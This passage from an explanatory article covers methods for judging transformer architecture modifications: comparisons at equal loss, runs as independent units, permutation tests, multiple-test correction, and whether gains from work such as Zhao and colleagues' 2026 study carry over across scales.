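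Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, controlled these factors unusually tightly. They compared 20 transformers with 1.2 billion parameters, one ordinary and 19 modified. Every model trained on about 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and each modified model's computation per training step was within 0.13% of the ordinary model's. They didn't tune any version separately, which is even-handed but can penalise a design that needs different settings.

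Interpretability should also be compared at equal loss. A model with a higher loss may have learned fewer functions, and its heads may look more separate because they do less. Specialisation scores also change during training, as they did in Pythia 6.9B. Suppose a new model finishes training with a loss of 2.60 and a separation score of 0.60, while an ordinary one finishes with a loss of 2.50 and a score of 0.45. If the ordinary model also scored 0.60 when its loss was 2.60, the new architecture has not improved separation at that loss.

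A checkpoint from partway through training is a convenient comparison, but it was saved while the learning rate was still high, which may affect its score. It is safer to train ordinary models of several sizes and plot their separation scores against their final losses. The new architecture is more interesting if its score is above that curve at the same loss.

Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal abilities. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently, raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 16 percentage points. The models should therefore also have similar scores on each ability being tested before any ablation.

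Besides the list of functions, researchers need to fix the type of ablation and the pass mark before seeing the results. Zeris first described a shuffled gap above 1 as a sign of genuine learning, but the follow-up required more than 4. The corrected four-band model, with a gap of 1.50, passes the first standard and fails the second. Its leak shows that the later standard was better, but a pass mark that can be changed after seeing the results provides little protection.

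### Training runs are the independent units

A model with 144 heads doesn't provide 144 independent tests of its architecture, because the heads trained together from one random start and adapted to one another. An unusual training run can therefore affect all of them.

Suppose that separation scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 between heads in the same run, and that the average score has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. A researcher compares one run of each architecture and finds a difference of 0.05. If the researcher treats the heads as independent, the standard error is 0.012, so the difference appears to be more than four standard errors. Including the variation between runs raises the standard error to 0.072, which makes the difference less than one standard error. The researcher should average over the heads first and count each run as a single observation.

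With few runs, a permutation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the variation. It asks how often a difference this large would appear if the architecture labels were assigned at random. Zhao and colleagues trained the ordinary model and a version called Softpick, which sets small attention weights to zero, with three seeds each. These are the average benchmark accuracies:

| Architecture | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
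|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4820 | 0.4815 | 0.4853 |
| Softpick | 0.4922 | 0.4905 | 0.4931 |

There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six results get the Softpick label. The real labelling gives the largest difference, because every Softpick run beat every ordinary run. The one-sided p-value, the share of labellings that favour Softpick at least this much, is 1/20, or 0.05. With three runs per side it can't be lower, however large the difference is.

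| Runs per architecture | Possible labellings | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 |

Zhao and colleagues used Welch's t-test and got a p-value of 0.0053 from the same six numbers. The t-test can give a lower p-value because it assumes the results follow a bell curve. Three runs per side are too few to check that assumption.

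Testing many architectures or metrics requires a stricter significance threshold, and therefore more runs. With 19 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0026 here. A permutation test can't produce a p-value that low with five runs per side, but it can with six. This is another reason to choose one main metric in advance.

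### Do architectural gains carry over?

Many reported gains disappear when someone else tests them. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 modifications to a transformer with about 220 million parameters. According to Zhao and colleagues, only about five gave a meaningful improvement.

Zhao and colleagues found similar results five years later. Of the 19 modifications they tested, six scored more than two baseline standard deviations above the ordinary model, six scored more than two below it, and seven were in between. After the Bonferroni correction, only the improvements from Softpick and HybridNorm (which changes where the model rescales its activations) remained statistically significant.

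Even those two are less certain than the paper's p-values suggest. The main calculation treats the spread of three baseline runs as exact. A t-test that accounts for uncertainty in the spread gives p-values of about 0.06 for the first Softpick run and 0.11 for the only HybridNorm run at that size, before any correction for multiple tests. Softpick's two extra runs strengthen its case, but HybridNorm has no similar support.

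The researchers then trained 12 of the modified versions with 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm failed to train with all three seeds, and two other versions also failed. Seven versions that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size did so again, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, although their order changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth. All seven were compared with the same single baseline run, so if that run scored unusually low, all seven gains would be overstated.

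The size of a gain can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient at a high loss and 29 times at a lower loss, which takes more computation to reach. A small experiment would have underestimated that advantage. But the gap between an older and a more modern transformer stayed roughly constant. A poor small-scale result therefore doesn't rule out a radically different architecture, but a claim that a modest change to attention will help more at larger scales needs evidence from those scales.

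*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) optimised architectures for individual tasks and tested each one on the other tasks. The choice of architecture made a large difference on algorithmic tasks but very little on seven code and language datasets. A large gain on an artificial copying task is therefore weak evidence that a new attention design will help with ordinary text.

Zhao and colleagues measured performance but not what the attention heads did. A claim that an architecture separates functions needs its own replication at a second model size and on different text, using the same metric and enough runs of both architectures to show how much the score varies.
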